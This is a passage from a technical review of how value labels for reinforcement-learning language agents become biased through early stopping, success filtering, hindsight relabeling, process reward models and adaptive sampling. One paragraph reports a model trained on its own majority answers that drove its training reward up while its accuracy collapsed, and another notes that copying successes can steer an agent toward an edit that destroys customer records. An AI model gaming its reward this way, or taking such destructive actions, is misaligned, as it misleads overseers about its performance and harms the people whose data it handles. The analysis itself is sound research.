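The gap is zero when the model picks its favourite token and grows as the choice becomes less likely. The software rescales the gap by its recent mean and spread to get $\tilde g_t$, then keeps a running average, $z_t = 0.9\,z_{t-1}+0.1\,\tilde g_t$. The run stops when

$$z_t>\beta\,\max\big(V(s_t),\,0.2\big),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction and $\beta$ is a multiplier that the software adjusts to keep the share of stopped runs near 25%. Promising states therefore get more leeway. At the initial $\beta$ of 7, the threshold is 5.6 for a state with a predicted value of 0.8 but only 2.1 for one with 0.3.

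A stopped run receives a final reward of −1, with no prediction of what might have followed. Li and colleagues cite Pardo's distinction between cut-offs and real endings, but treat their own cut-offs as real endings. This gives correct labels only if every stopped run would have failed. The size of the penalty also matters, as Wang and colleagues warned. If a wrong but finished answer earns 0, as in a simple correctness score, a stopped run scores lower than a failed one, and R's label would be 0.27 − 0.45 = −0.18, which can't be a probability because it is negative.

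With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat PPO and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, on all three math tests while generating fewer tokens. It scored 85.8% to PPO's 82.9% on AMC 2023, another school competition, and 87.4% to 85.4% on the MATH-500 problem set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1% across the tests with the method, compared with 57.0% with PPO, and used 13% fewer tokens. The AIME results for the larger model include versions of *ESPO* with one part removed or replaced.

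| Method | AIME 2024 score (%) | Tokens generated in training (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45.3 | 1,072 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 1,035 |
| *ESPO* | 46.3 | 839 |
| Stop on the token gap alone | 44.8 | 1,087 |
| No warm-up for the value model | 44.2 | 858 |
| Stop on low value alone | 44.0 | 1,090 |
| No failure penalty | 43.7 | 902 |
| Stop at random | 42.4 | 856 |

Every altered version scored below ordinary PPO, so the benefit seems to depend on getting several details right. The lead over PPO is also only one point on a 30-question exam.

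Li and colleagues take the poor result for random stopping as proof that the gain comes from where the runs stop, not from shorter runs. That is a fair reading, but biased labels may also contribute to the poor result. Stopping a quarter of runs at random leaves the labels unbiased if the pipeline drops those runs, but lowers R's label from 0.30 to 0.225 if it records them as failures. In the second case, random stopping adds many more false failures than a rule that usually picks bad runs.

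*ESPO* makes fewer such mistakes but still makes some. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stopping recoverable runs introduces "an inherent objective bias". To measure it, they let solutions run to the end and checked which ones the rule would have stopped. On average, 2.7% of solutions in a batch met the condition for stopping but turned out to be correct. If that is a share of all solutions, stopping them lowers the average label by 0.027, and at a stopping rate of 25%, about one stopped solution in nine would have succeeded. Elsewhere they describe the 2.7% as a share of correct solutions, which would make the bias smaller.

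The average may also obscure which solutions the rule misjudges. Unlikely choices trigger the rule, so it misses wrong solutions in which the model is confident and sometimes stops correct ones that take an unusual route. In a state where the usual action fails and only an unusual one leads to recovery, such a rule would remove the recoveries and make the state look hopeless. Li and colleagues didn't test this case, but they found that their model kept more variety in its choices than one trained with PPO, which is some evidence against a general loss of exploration.

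### Recording predicted outcomes

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) labels a stopped run with its predicted outcome. Its system, Precog-RM, uses a fixed text encoder to turn each of the agent's actions and each response from the environment into a list of numbers. A small network condenses the sequence into a single point. For each task, the system averages the points of known successes and those of known failures, then estimates a partial run's chance of success from its distance to each average. It stops the run if the estimate rises above a threshold $\theta$ or falls below $1-\theta$, and records the predicted outcome as the reward. The reward is always a full success or failure, so an estimate of 0.85 becomes a 1.

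They first tested the predictions on tasks that the system had not trained on. With $\theta$ at 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs on a customer-service benchmark, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. On a benchmark for calling software functions, it stopped 37% and was correct for 90%. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.8 raised the stopped shares to 69% and 56%, but accuracy fell to 74% and 77%. The system was overconfident at this setting, since it should be right at least 80% of the time if it stops runs only when it is at least 80% confident. On a medical-diagnosis benchmark, its accuracy was near chance at every threshold, though it stopped only a quarter of runs at 0.8.

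Gill and colleagues then used the system while training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on retail customer-service tasks, with 16 runs per task. The known outcomes came either from the current training or from another model's runs, collected in advance. In some settings, four of the 16 runs for each task always continued to the end.

| Source of known outcomes | $\theta$ | Runs always completed | Compute saved (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
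|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 16 | 0 | 35.0 ± 3.6 |
| Current training | 0.80 | 4 | 10.1 | 35.6 ± 2.1 |
| Current training | 0.70 | 4 | 25.3 | 32.2 ± 2.8 |
| Current training | 0.70 | 0 | 35.5 | 32.8 ± 6.1 |
| Current training | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0 | 30.8 ± 3.0 |
| In advance | 0.80 | 0 | 47.3 | 31.9 ± 3.7 |
| In advance | 0.70 | 0 | 63.0 | 28.3 ± 3.4 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs, so most of the differences are uncertain, but the pass rate tends to fall as the compute savings grow. The agent started at a pass rate of 20.8%. The setting that saved 47.3% of the compute kept 78% of the improvement from ordinary training, and the one that saved 63% kept 53%.

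Before the live training, Gill and colleagues replayed the system over finished runs from ordinary GRPO training. Because they knew how each run had ended, they could compare predicted rewards with real ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the predicted rewards understated the group average by 0.04, whether the known outcomes came from the current training or had been collected in advance. At 0.9, the shortfall was 0.01 with outcomes from the current training and 0.03 with those collected in advance. Gill and colleagues judged the shortfall small enough to train without a correction.

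The mean absolute error was much larger, at 0.16 and 0.18 for a threshold of 0.8. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel when averaged over many groups, but each state gets its own label. If a group had R's true success rate of 0.30, an error of 0.16 would produce a label of 0.14 or 0.46. The replay also can't show whether the errors are worse for difficult tasks, since the 0.04 is an average over all tasks. Even so, the replay is the closest this literature has to a direct test of labels built from predicted outcomes.

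The live training provides weaker evidence about the labels. Late in training, average rewards were between 0.29 and 0.37 with early stopping, compared with 0.30 without it. Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that predicted rewards don't bias the comparison within groups. But these averages include the predicted rewards, so a predictor that overestimates rewards would also raise them. On the final test, which used real outcomes, five of the six settings had a lower pass rate than ordinary training.

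### A value model that chooses its own evidence

A value model that is used to stop runs also determines which outcomes it is trained on. If a state has a true value of 0.4, its first ten runs will include at most one success about one time in twenty, so the model may start by predicting 0.1. If the rule is to stop any run with a predicted value below 0.2, no later run from that state will finish.

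The effect on the model's prediction depends on how the pipeline labels the stopped runs. If it drops them, the model gets no new evidence about the state, and the prediction changes only through what the network learns from other states. If it records them as failures, each one adds a 0 and the prediction falls further. If it records the model's own estimate of 0.1, the model is trained to reproduce that estimate.

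An overestimate is easier to correct when the rule stops only runs that look bad. If the model gives a state 0.6 when the true value is 0.1, the runs continue, most of them fail, and the prediction comes down. Precog-RM lacks this safeguard because it also stops runs that it predicts will succeed. If it wrongly predicts success from a risky state, it records successes there, and no failures appear to contradict them. Correcting a state's prediction also doesn't correct the labels of earlier states, so R's label stays at 0.49 as long as the pipeline drops bad runs after R.

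*ESPO* contains a version of the failure loop. A false stop lowers the value of the states before it, which lowers the threshold there and makes further stops more likely. Three features should slow this. The threshold stops falling once the predicted value reaches 0.2, the multiplier holds the overall stopping rate near 25%, and a warm-up period trains the value model on complete runs before it influences stopping. Removing the warm-up lowered the AIME score by two points. Li and colleagues report the value model's training loss, but that measures how well the model matches its labels, which already count false stops as failures.

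In Precog-RM, the main network stays fixed while the agent trains, and only the collection of known outcomes changes. If those outcomes come from the current training and no runs are exempt from early stopping, the new examples are all runs whose outcomes the system could not predict confidently. Xu and colleagues also train their predictor on surviving runs, but they select survivors at random, with odds that depend on the predicted score. If runs at every score have some chance of surviving, the success rate at each score is correct but the average for the group is too high, as with the warned runs earlier.

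A related experiment without early stopping shows how far this sort of loop can drift. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a language model trained on mathematics problems using its own most common answer as the correct one, and ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. Its training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Majority voting is a cruder source of labels than a predictor trained on real outcomes, so this is a warning about the mechanism, not an estimate of the risk in *ESPO* or Precog-RM.

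### Better agents with inaccurate values

Like the *QLASS* labels, early predictions can be useful guidance even when they are poor estimates of success. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops a coding agent after 40 turns and has a judge model score the unfinished work against criteria written for that task, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug or tested its fix. Another model wrote the criteria beforehand by comparing earlier runs whose outcomes were known, but the agent's training uses no final results.

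The trained agent fixed 51.6% of the bugs in a test set of real software problems, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete runs, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The confidence intervals cover only the randomness of testing, so training the agents again could change which one does better. The scores were only loosely related to the outcomes. Among 21,938 pairs of runs, the run with the better score also did better on the final tests 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

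Part of the explanation is that training subtracts the group's average from each score, which removes any error shared by the whole group. Suppose two unfinished runs have true chances of success of 0.1 and 0.5, and the judge gives them 0.6 and 1.0. After subtraction, both pairs become −0.2 and +0.2, so the agent learns the same thing from either. As value labels, however, both scores are too high by 0.5. Yao and colleagues also suggest that the scores reward useful behaviour that a pass-or-fail test misses, which would help the agent but move the scores further from a success probability.

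They argue that the accuracy of the scores for unfinished runs can't be measured reliably, because finishing a run once gives only one success or failure. Finishing many runs from the same point would measure it, but would require the computation that early stopping is meant to save. None of these studies trains the same value model under all three treatments and compares its predictions with true success rates, so the size of the bias in a trained model is unknown.

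## What happens when successes are favoured?

Success filters act on finished runs, and many pipelines apply them to groups of runs that start from the same state. If a group holds $N$ independent runs and the true probability of success is $p$, the whole group fails with probability $(1-p)^N$. That expression is enough to work out what several common filters do to a label. (A search that halts at its first success also favours successes, but its effect depends on how it explores.)

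### Any success counts

One rule labels a state 1 if at least one of its runs succeeds and 0 if none does. *ReST-MCTS* uses a version of it for the steps of a solution. A network trained on many such labels learns their average,

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With eight runs, the risky state R scores 0.94 instead of 0.30, and the safe state S scores more than 0.9999 instead of 0.80. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.06. An agent that consults a person when the score is below 0.5 would do so only where the true value is under 0.083.

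More runs make the error larger. The rule correctly estimates the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. That is the right number for someone who can try eight times and keep the best result, but it is too high for the owners of a live database, who get only one attempt.

A developer could in principle correct the bias by solving the formula for $p$, but the predictions cluster near 1, where small network errors become much larger errors in $p$. For example, predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to true values of 0.44 and 0.58, so a network error of 0.009 becomes an error of 0.14.

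### Dropping groups by their outcomes

Other pipelines discard a group if every run in it failed. Those groups contain no successes, so deleting them leaves the total number of successes unchanged and reduces only the number of runs. The average label among the remaining groups is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

Every group of eight runs that survives pruning has at least one success, so its average can't fall below 0.125. This raises the label of a state worth 0.05 to 0.149 but hardly changes the label of a state worth 0.5. A state worth 0.01 gets 0.129, which makes it look almost as good as the state worth 0.05. Larger groups reduce this bias, and with 16 runs per group the state worth 0.05 gets 0.089. With groups of one, the pipeline keeps only successful runs, so every state gets a label of 1.

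The formula assumes that all runs start from the labeled state. If eight runs start earlier in the task and seven of them go through S, the group almost certainly contains a success, so a failure from R stays in the data. The filter therefore does the most harm on tasks where every route is hard.

Pipelines based on GRPO have a reason to drop all-success groups as well, because a group with identical outcomes teaches the policy nothing. The average then becomes

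$$\frac{p-p^N}{1-(1-p)^N-p^N},$$

which raises low values and lowers high ones. With eight runs, all three rules give these average labels:

| True value | Any success counts | Groups with at least one success | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.337 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 0.30 (R) | 0.942 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 (S) | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.851 |

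Keeping only mixed groups makes a value model overestimate the chance of success where failure is likely and underestimate it where failure is rare. A state that fails in 1 of 100 runs appears to fail in about 13. This pessimism might be welcome if those rare failures are ruinous, but it also hides the difference between a 1% risk and a 5% risk.

Using the same runs both to select a group and to label it can bias the labels. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) profiles its training problems and removes those with a pass rate of 0 or 100%. If fresh runs then supply the rewards, the labels for the remaining problems are unbiased, but the value model gets no training data from the hardest and easiest problems.

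### How luck gets the credit

Keeping only good outcomes causes a further problem when those outcomes depend partly on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies agents that learn by imitation. A network learns which action people or programs took in past runs that ended with a given reward. At test time the user asks for a high reward, and the network picks the action that usually preceded a high reward in those runs.

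Their simplest example is a game with three actions, which the data contain in equal numbers. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that averages −2.5, which fits a payout of 1 half the time and a loss of 6 otherwise. The remaining action is a different gamble that never pays exactly 1. Suppose the user asks for a reward of 1. Of 300 recorded plays, 100 took the safe action and all of them qualify, while 100 took the −2.5 gamble and 50 qualify. A third of the qualifying plays are therefore gambles, and an agent that copies them earns on average

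$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5)+\tfrac{2}{3}(1)=-0.17.$$

The agent could have received the 1 it asked for on every play, but it loses money instead. More data from the same source wouldn't help, because the 50 losing gambles never enter the sample. A value model trained on the qualifying plays would make an even larger error, since it would score the gamble at 1.

In the experiment, the best such agent averaged −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it won 57% of games, and using all five million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not help. Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of agent can reliably achieve an outcome only if selecting runs with that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Their method sorts runs into clusters that carry no information about chance events, then labels each run with its cluster's average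 reward. In the gambling game, a cluster could contain every play of the same action, so the average would include the losses. The method scored the full 1.0 in that game and won 81% of the 2048 games.

The database agent faces the same problem when it edits the live table. Suppose customers leave the table quiet a quarter of the time. An edit succeeds 90% of the time when the table is quiet and 10% when it is busy, so R is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. On average, 100 runs produce 30 successes, 22.5 of them while the table is quiet. In a dataset of only successes, the table therefore appears quiet three-quarters of the time.

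### Relabeling a failure as a success at something else

A run that misses its goal usually achieves something else. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which robotics researchers have used since 2017, stores such a run again as a success at whatever it did achieve. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, the agent can use that run to learn how to push a block there. HER is valuable when successes are rare, because the agent can then learn how to reach some goal from every run.

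In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that relabeling is unbiased in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Determinism means that each state and action can lead to only one next state, so choosing the goal afterwards can't make a lucky next state look more likely than it is.

This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Blier and Ollivier add an action that moves the agent to a random position and freezes it there, and they prove that HER overestimates that action's value for every goal. Suppose there are 100 positions and the pipeline replaces the goal in four samples out of five, a common setting. The jump reaches any particular position 1% of the time. But in relabeled samples with that position as the goal, the jump always succeeds, because the pipeline sets the goal to wherever the agent landed.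 Ignoring discounting, the estimated value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.80. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose the jump every time.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias and derive its size. Leaving out the terms for the policy's own goal and the steps remaining, their formula is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\text{goal chosen})=\frac{P(\text{goal chosen}\mid s')}{P(\text{goal chosen}\mid s,a)}\;P(s'\mid s,a),$$

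where $s'$ is the next state and the goal comes from what the run later achieved. The same ratio describes the quiet table. An edit succeeds with probability 0.9 if the table is quiet and 0.3 overall, so quiet moments are three times too common among the successes. Busy moments are a third as common as they should be.

The correction uses a form of importance weighting, with each sample weighted by roughly the inverse of this ratio. It also mixes in some randomly chosen goals so that every next state has some chance of appearing. Extreme weights make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues clip them. Performance was best with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3, although these only partly correct a large bias. Fully correcting the quiet table example would take weights of a third and three. With the clipped weights, rescaled to add up to 1, the table would still appear quiet 64% of the time.

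Even so, the corrected agents behaved more cautiously. In a simulation where a car had to pass a traffic light, the agent trained with HER ran the red light, while the corrected agent waited. In another, a robot threw a ball that wind might blow off course, and the correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. When a physical robot had to navigate around a blocked shortcut, it reached six of ten goals with the correction and four without, but that is too few trials to be conclusive. On deterministic tasks the two methods performed about equally, as the theory predicts.

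Schramm and colleagues show that, with continuous goals, the uncorrected target for the agent's original goal can be unbiased, yet the network may still get that goal's value wrong because it also trains on biased targets for other goals. Their proof requires that the state contain everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task didn't meet this requirement because the wind, which stayed fixed throughout each run, was hidden from the robot, and the corrected value model underestimated the rewards.

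*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabeling to language agents. One language model writes a new request to match what the run produced, and another checks it. In one example, an agent had to find which of a user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update, and it found none. The pipeline changed the request to ask for all the user's open issues with their dates, which the run had produced. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, human raters judged 97% of a sample of accepted relabelings valid.

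Ding also proves an "unbiasedness" result, which is narrower than its name suggests. It shows that if the checker is perfect, every accepted run is a genuine demonstration of its new goal. But a run can succeed by luck, like a winning gamble, and the proof doesn't cover how often the same actions would succeed if repeated.

In ToolBench, agents call remote services. About a quarter of the failures there are tool errors, which Ding attributes to unreliable services, and the rule-based version of the pipeline discards runs with these errors. A value model trained on the remaining runs would probably overestimate how reliable the services are. The experiments don't measure this because they train policies, not value models.

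### Right steps and promising states

Researchers have run much larger experiments on labels of this kind in mathematical reasoning. A *process reward model* is a network that judges whether each step of a solution is correct. Human checking is expensive, so many developers have a language model complete the solution several times from each step, then use the final answers to infer whether the step is correct.

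In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team labeled solution steps for about 500,000 problems, using eight completions per step. They labeled steps in two ways, by whether any completion succeeded and by the share that did. They then deleted every step after the first one labeled 0, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer matters once the solution has gone wrong.

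Later steps matter for a value model because a solution can recover. At a state with a value of 0.05, all eight completions fail about two times in three, and the deletion then removes all later steps, including any recovery. The labels on the remaining steps don't change, but each solution now contributes at most one step labeled 0, so the training data contains little evidence about the later steps of failing attempts.

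The Qwen team compared sources of labels on two tests. In one, the model has to find the first error in a solution. This test is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the other, the model picks the best of eight answers.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy when picking from eight answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
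| Completions, public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human judgments | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were much better for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset. On solutions that contained a mistake but still reached the right answer, the model trained on human labels found the mistake 38% of the time. The same base model trained on the public completion data found it 4% of the time.

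The any-success rule doesn't seem to explain this gap, because models trained on the two kinds of completion label both averaged 40.2 in a separate comparison. The more basic problem is that completions measure how likely the solver is to finish correctly from a step, not whether the step is right. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction, and say that training on completions brings the principles of a value model into a process reward model.

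The distinction also gives the any-success rule a good defence. A correct step in a hard problem may lead to the right answer only three times in ten, because the solver makes mistakes later. A label of 0.94 is then closer to the truth about the step's correctness than the misleading 0.3, though it is still not a reasonable estimate of R's value. The Qwen team tried stricter thresholds, up to seven successes in eight, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. After they discarded solutions where completions and a language-model judge disagreed about the error, the any-success labels clearly beat the proportions.

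*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared completion labels with human annotations on 3,400 solutions. On problems the solver usually failed, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because the solver couldn't finish even from a correct step. For the stronger Qwen solver, labels that placed the error too late were most common on problems it usually got right, since it could repair a mistake and carry on. For a weaker Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly across problems.

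To make a step's score depend less on the solver, Ding and colleagues divide the share of successful completions by the solver's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. They do this only near the first suspected error. If 30% of the completions from a step succeed, the step scores 0.5 on a problem the solver gets right 60% of the time and 1 on a problem it gets right 30% of the time. The adjustment makes sense when the score is meant to measure whether the step is correct, but the adjusted score no longer estimates the probability of success.

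The model trained with the full method reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 from human labels. The paper emphasises a rise from 19.9, but that is the score of the untrained base model when asked to act as a critic, so not all of the gain comes from cleaner labels.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, focus on self-correction. A language model checks whether each successful completion succeeded by explicitly revising the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This raised F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. Several rounds of retraining, in which the reward model's own scores replaced labels that differed strongly from them, raised it further to 57.4.

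Suppose 12 of the 30 successes from R come from runs where the agent notices the bad edit and undoes it. Those recoveries are real, so they belong in R's value of 0.30, and counting them as failures would lower the label to 0.18. A change that improves step labels can therefore make value labels worse, and high error-finding scores don't show that a value model is accurate.

### Correct answers reached by guessing

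Qian and colleagues measured luck more directly by cutting off finished solutions from two language models after 90% of the reasoning and generating new endings. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average, yet each original solution had earned the full reward of 1. Many wrong solutions had the opposite problem, since their reasoning often led to a correct answer on another try.

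If a pipeline keeps both successful and failed runs, their errors cancel on average. A success filter removes the unlucky answers, so the errors from the lucky ones no longer cancel. Extra rewards for short solutions add to the problem, because the gap between the original result and the new endings was largest in short runs.

As a remedy, Qian and colleagues replaced each solution's reward with the average reward of eight new endings, which roughly doubled the computation needed to generate solutions. On the 2026 AIME, one of the two models rose from 89.6% to 95.4%, compared with 91.5% under ordinary GRPO. Giving GRPO 128 complete solutions per problem instead of 16 raised that model's score only to 91.9%, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain the improvement. The other model gained just one point over GRPO. Each method's reported scores come from the training checkpoint that did best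 on the same exams, which inflates them all.

### Agents that see only survivors

Records filtered for success can also mislead an agent that reads them without training on them. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 language models to design drones that would survive a mission. The models could see damage only on drones that returned. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most survivors have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna is tempting, but it makes detection more likely.

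Models that worked in several steps could test designs on up to 200 drones before submitting one. Their final designs survived 63.8% of the time when the records contained this selection bias and 72.5% when Chen and colleagues balanced the sample. For models that had to answer in one turn, balancing the sample raised the survival rate from 65.4% to 72.6%. In about a tenth of the multi-step sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a stronger one.

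Chen and colleagues suggest that early biased observations lead agents to test the wrong designs, which then produce more misleading data. This resembles the loop in which a value model guides its own search, but the benchmark doesn't train any value models.

### Why success filters can still improve an agent

An agent can improve by copying successes even if the data would ruin a value model. Suppose it chooses S and R equally often, so that it succeeds 55% of the time. Among its successes, S outnumbers R by 0.8 to 0.3. An agent that copies those choices goes to S 73% of the time and succeeds 66% of the time. In general, if $\bar p$ is the average success rate over the agent's choices, one round of perfect copying at a single decision changes it to

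$$\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

Since a variance can't be negative, this round of copying never lowers the success rate. It works because successful actions appear more often, even though every run in the dataset has the label 1. A value model trained on those labels would give S and R the same score.

In Ding's results on WebArena, a language model with 7 billion parameters completed 8.2% of unfamiliar tasks before training and 17.8% after training on 500 successful runs. Training on 3,000 failed runs with their original goals gave 13.9%, and the full relabeling method reached 26.5%. An older model, GPT-3.5, had generated the runs, so part of the gain may come from imitating it.

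Repeating the process with fresh data can even reduce the credit given to luck. In the gambling game, the agent gambles a third of the time after one round of copying plays that paid 1. If it plays again and copies the new winners, it then gambles a fifth of the time and earns 0.3 on average. The losing gambles are still missing from the data it copies, but they use up attempts that would otherwise have produced winners.

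The filter still doesn't account for how bad a failure is. An edit that works 99 times in 100 and destroys the customer records the other time will produce more successes than a cautious edit that works 95 times and otherwise does nothing. Copying successes would steer the agent toward the destructive edit.

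## Does uneven exploration push values up or down?

The database agent's labels can be wrong even if its search finishes every run and records every outcome, with no monitor or success filter. This is because the search divides its runs unevenly. It uses the results so far to decide where to explore next, so the number of runs behind an average depends on the outcomes in that average.

Statisticians study this problem with the *multi-armed bandit*, a model of repeated choice among several options, called "arms", whose average payoffs are unknown. Each state in a search is a small bandit problem whose arms are the branches that could be tried next.

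### Giving more runs to good branches

Search usually favours branches that have done well so far. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under this preference, each option's average result is, in expectation, at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if an option's own results don't affect how often the selection rule picks it.

The theorem has two conditions. The first, "Exploit", requires that if a rule picks an option, it would also pick that option if its average were higher and everything else stayed the same. The second, which matters only with three or more options, requires that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. A greedy rule, which always picks the highest average, meets both conditions. So do upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which add a bonus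 to options with few samples.

Their smallest example has two options and three runs. Each option gets one run, and the third run goes to whichever did better, with ties going to the first option. If the true success rates are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

Suppose both options are branches with R's true value of 0.30. The first branch then averages 0.27 and the second 0.23. The second branch gets another run only if its first run succeeded and the first branch failed. That extra run fails 70% of the time, which lowers the second branch's average from 1 to 0.5. If the second branch starts with a failure, its average stays at 0 because it gets no second run.

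The bias is largest when a single result can change how often the search returns to a branch. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that the greedy rule's average estimate of the best option's value leveled off below the true value. With lil'UCB, a confidence-bound rule, this bias soon disappeared. The weaker options could remain underrated for a long time under either rule.

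### Stopping on good news and choosing the winner

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners. The earlier paper's theorem applies when the analyst fixes the option and the stopping time in advance. A real search may stop because it has found something good and then report the branch that looks best, both of which push the average up.

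In the two-branch example, both branches are underrated on average, at 0.27 and 0.23, but the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.44. The estimate for a particular branch therefore tends to be too low, while the estimate for whichever branch looks best tends to be too high.

Shin and colleagues call a rule "optimistic" if a better result from a branch makes the search sample that branch more, stop sooner or choose it more readily. Optimistic sampling biases the branch's average down, while optimistic stopping and choosing bias it up. These directions hold when only one of the three decisions depends on the results. If all three do, the net bias can be in either direction. They prove that when lil'UCB, a method for finding the best option, stops and reports an option, that option's average is always biased up, even though the sampling rule alone would bias it down. Whether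 other such methods share this property was an open question.

Stopping rules can also bias the values of losing branches downward. In one simulation, samples alternated between two options until the first led by a large enough margin or 200 samples had been taken in total. The first option's average came out too high and the second's too low. A search that stops once S is clearly ahead of R would probably overrate S and underrate R.

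All these cases follow from one formula. Let $N$ be the number of runs from a branch, $\bar Y$ their average outcome and $\mu$ the true value. The search decides whether to start a run before it knows the outcome, so each run is still a fair draw with success probability $\mu$. The expected number of successes is therefore $\mu E[N]$, a result known as Wald's identity. Since the number of successes is also $\bar Y N$,

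$$E[\bar Y]-\mu=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar Y,N)}{E[N]}.$$

If the average tends to be higher when there are more runs, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. If it tends to be lower, the bias is positive.

The search could sample R, whose true value is 0.30, under either of two rules. Under the first, it makes one run and adds a second only if that run succeeds. The average is 0 with probability 0.7, 0.5 with probability 0.21 and 1 with probability 0.09, so its expected value is 0.195. The expected number of runs is 1.3 and the covariance between the number of runs and the average is 0.1365, so the bias is −0.1365/1.3 = −0.105.

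Under the second rule, the search keeps running until the first success. The average is then one divided by the number of runs, and its expected value is

$$\frac{\mu\ln(1/\mu)}{1-\mu}=\frac{0.3\times1.204}{0.7}=0.516.$$

Under the one-half rule, that is just enough to stop the agent from consulting a person. The relative error is larger in harder states. A state worth 0.05 gets 0.158, about three times its true value, while S gets 0.89 instead of 0.80. Zhai and colleagues' tree search uses this type of stopping rule, halting once a run earns the full reward, but it also spreads its runs over many branches.

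Some newer systems decide whether to add runs by comparing the first results with a prediction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, train language models on mathematics with four runs per problem, and add more, up to 16, only when the four results conflict with a value model's forecast. This works out to a gap of more than 0.25 between the observed and predicted success rates. Their error analysis treats the average of the runs as unbiased, which is correct when the number of runs is fixed but not when it depends on the results.

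In a simplified version where every conflict brings the total straight to 16 runs, the average moves toward the wrong prediction it is meant to check. If the value model predicts 0.1 for R, the search stops after zero or one success in four and continues after two or more. The extra runs correct only lucky starts, so the expected average is 0.23. If the model predicts 0.9, the extra runs correct unlucky starts instead, and the expected average is 0.33.

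These errors are modest next to the standard error of four runs, which is 0.23. The system blends the average with the prediction, deliberately accepting some bias to reduce noise. It outperformed GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, as did versions with a fixed four or eight runs, so the benefit doesn't depend on the adaptive rule.

### One label per node or one per run

Each *node* in a search tree is one occurrence of a state. R may appear as a node in thousands of trees, and a pipeline can combine these nodes in two ways. It can label each node with the average of its runs and give every node equal weight in training, or it can label each run separately, so that a node with ten runs counts ten times as much as a node with one.

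The choice between pooling all runs and averaging the node averages determines whether the biases above remain. Suppose 1,000 nodes are identical to R, and the search adds a second run only after a success. The first runs produce 300 successes, and the 300 second runs produce another 90. Pooling all the runs gives 390 successes in 1,300, or exactly 0.30, whereas the average of the 1,000 node averages is 0.195. If the search instead runs each node until its first success, the 1,000 nodes produce 1,000 successes in about 3,333 runs, which is again 0.30, but the average of the node averages is 0.516.

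Weighting by runs works because of Wald's identity. The lucky nodes have more runs, which dilute their averages, and the extra weight on those nodes exactly offsets the dilution. The identity applies only if the search finishes and records every run it starts, so it doesn't help with the pruned runs of the earlier sections.

Both kinds of weighting are in use. Liu and colleagues copy the final result of an interaction onto every stage, so each run supplies its own label. Zhai and colleagues average the runs below an action and train on the average, so an action with two runs can count as much as an action with twenty. If a pipeline saves the averages but not the run counts, nobody can recover the run-weighted figure later.

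#### Nodes that look the same but aren't

Weighting by runs is correct only if the pooled nodes have the same true value. Suppose half the R nodes have a true value of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, like the runs with and without a warning earlier, but the agent's prompt no longer shows which is which.

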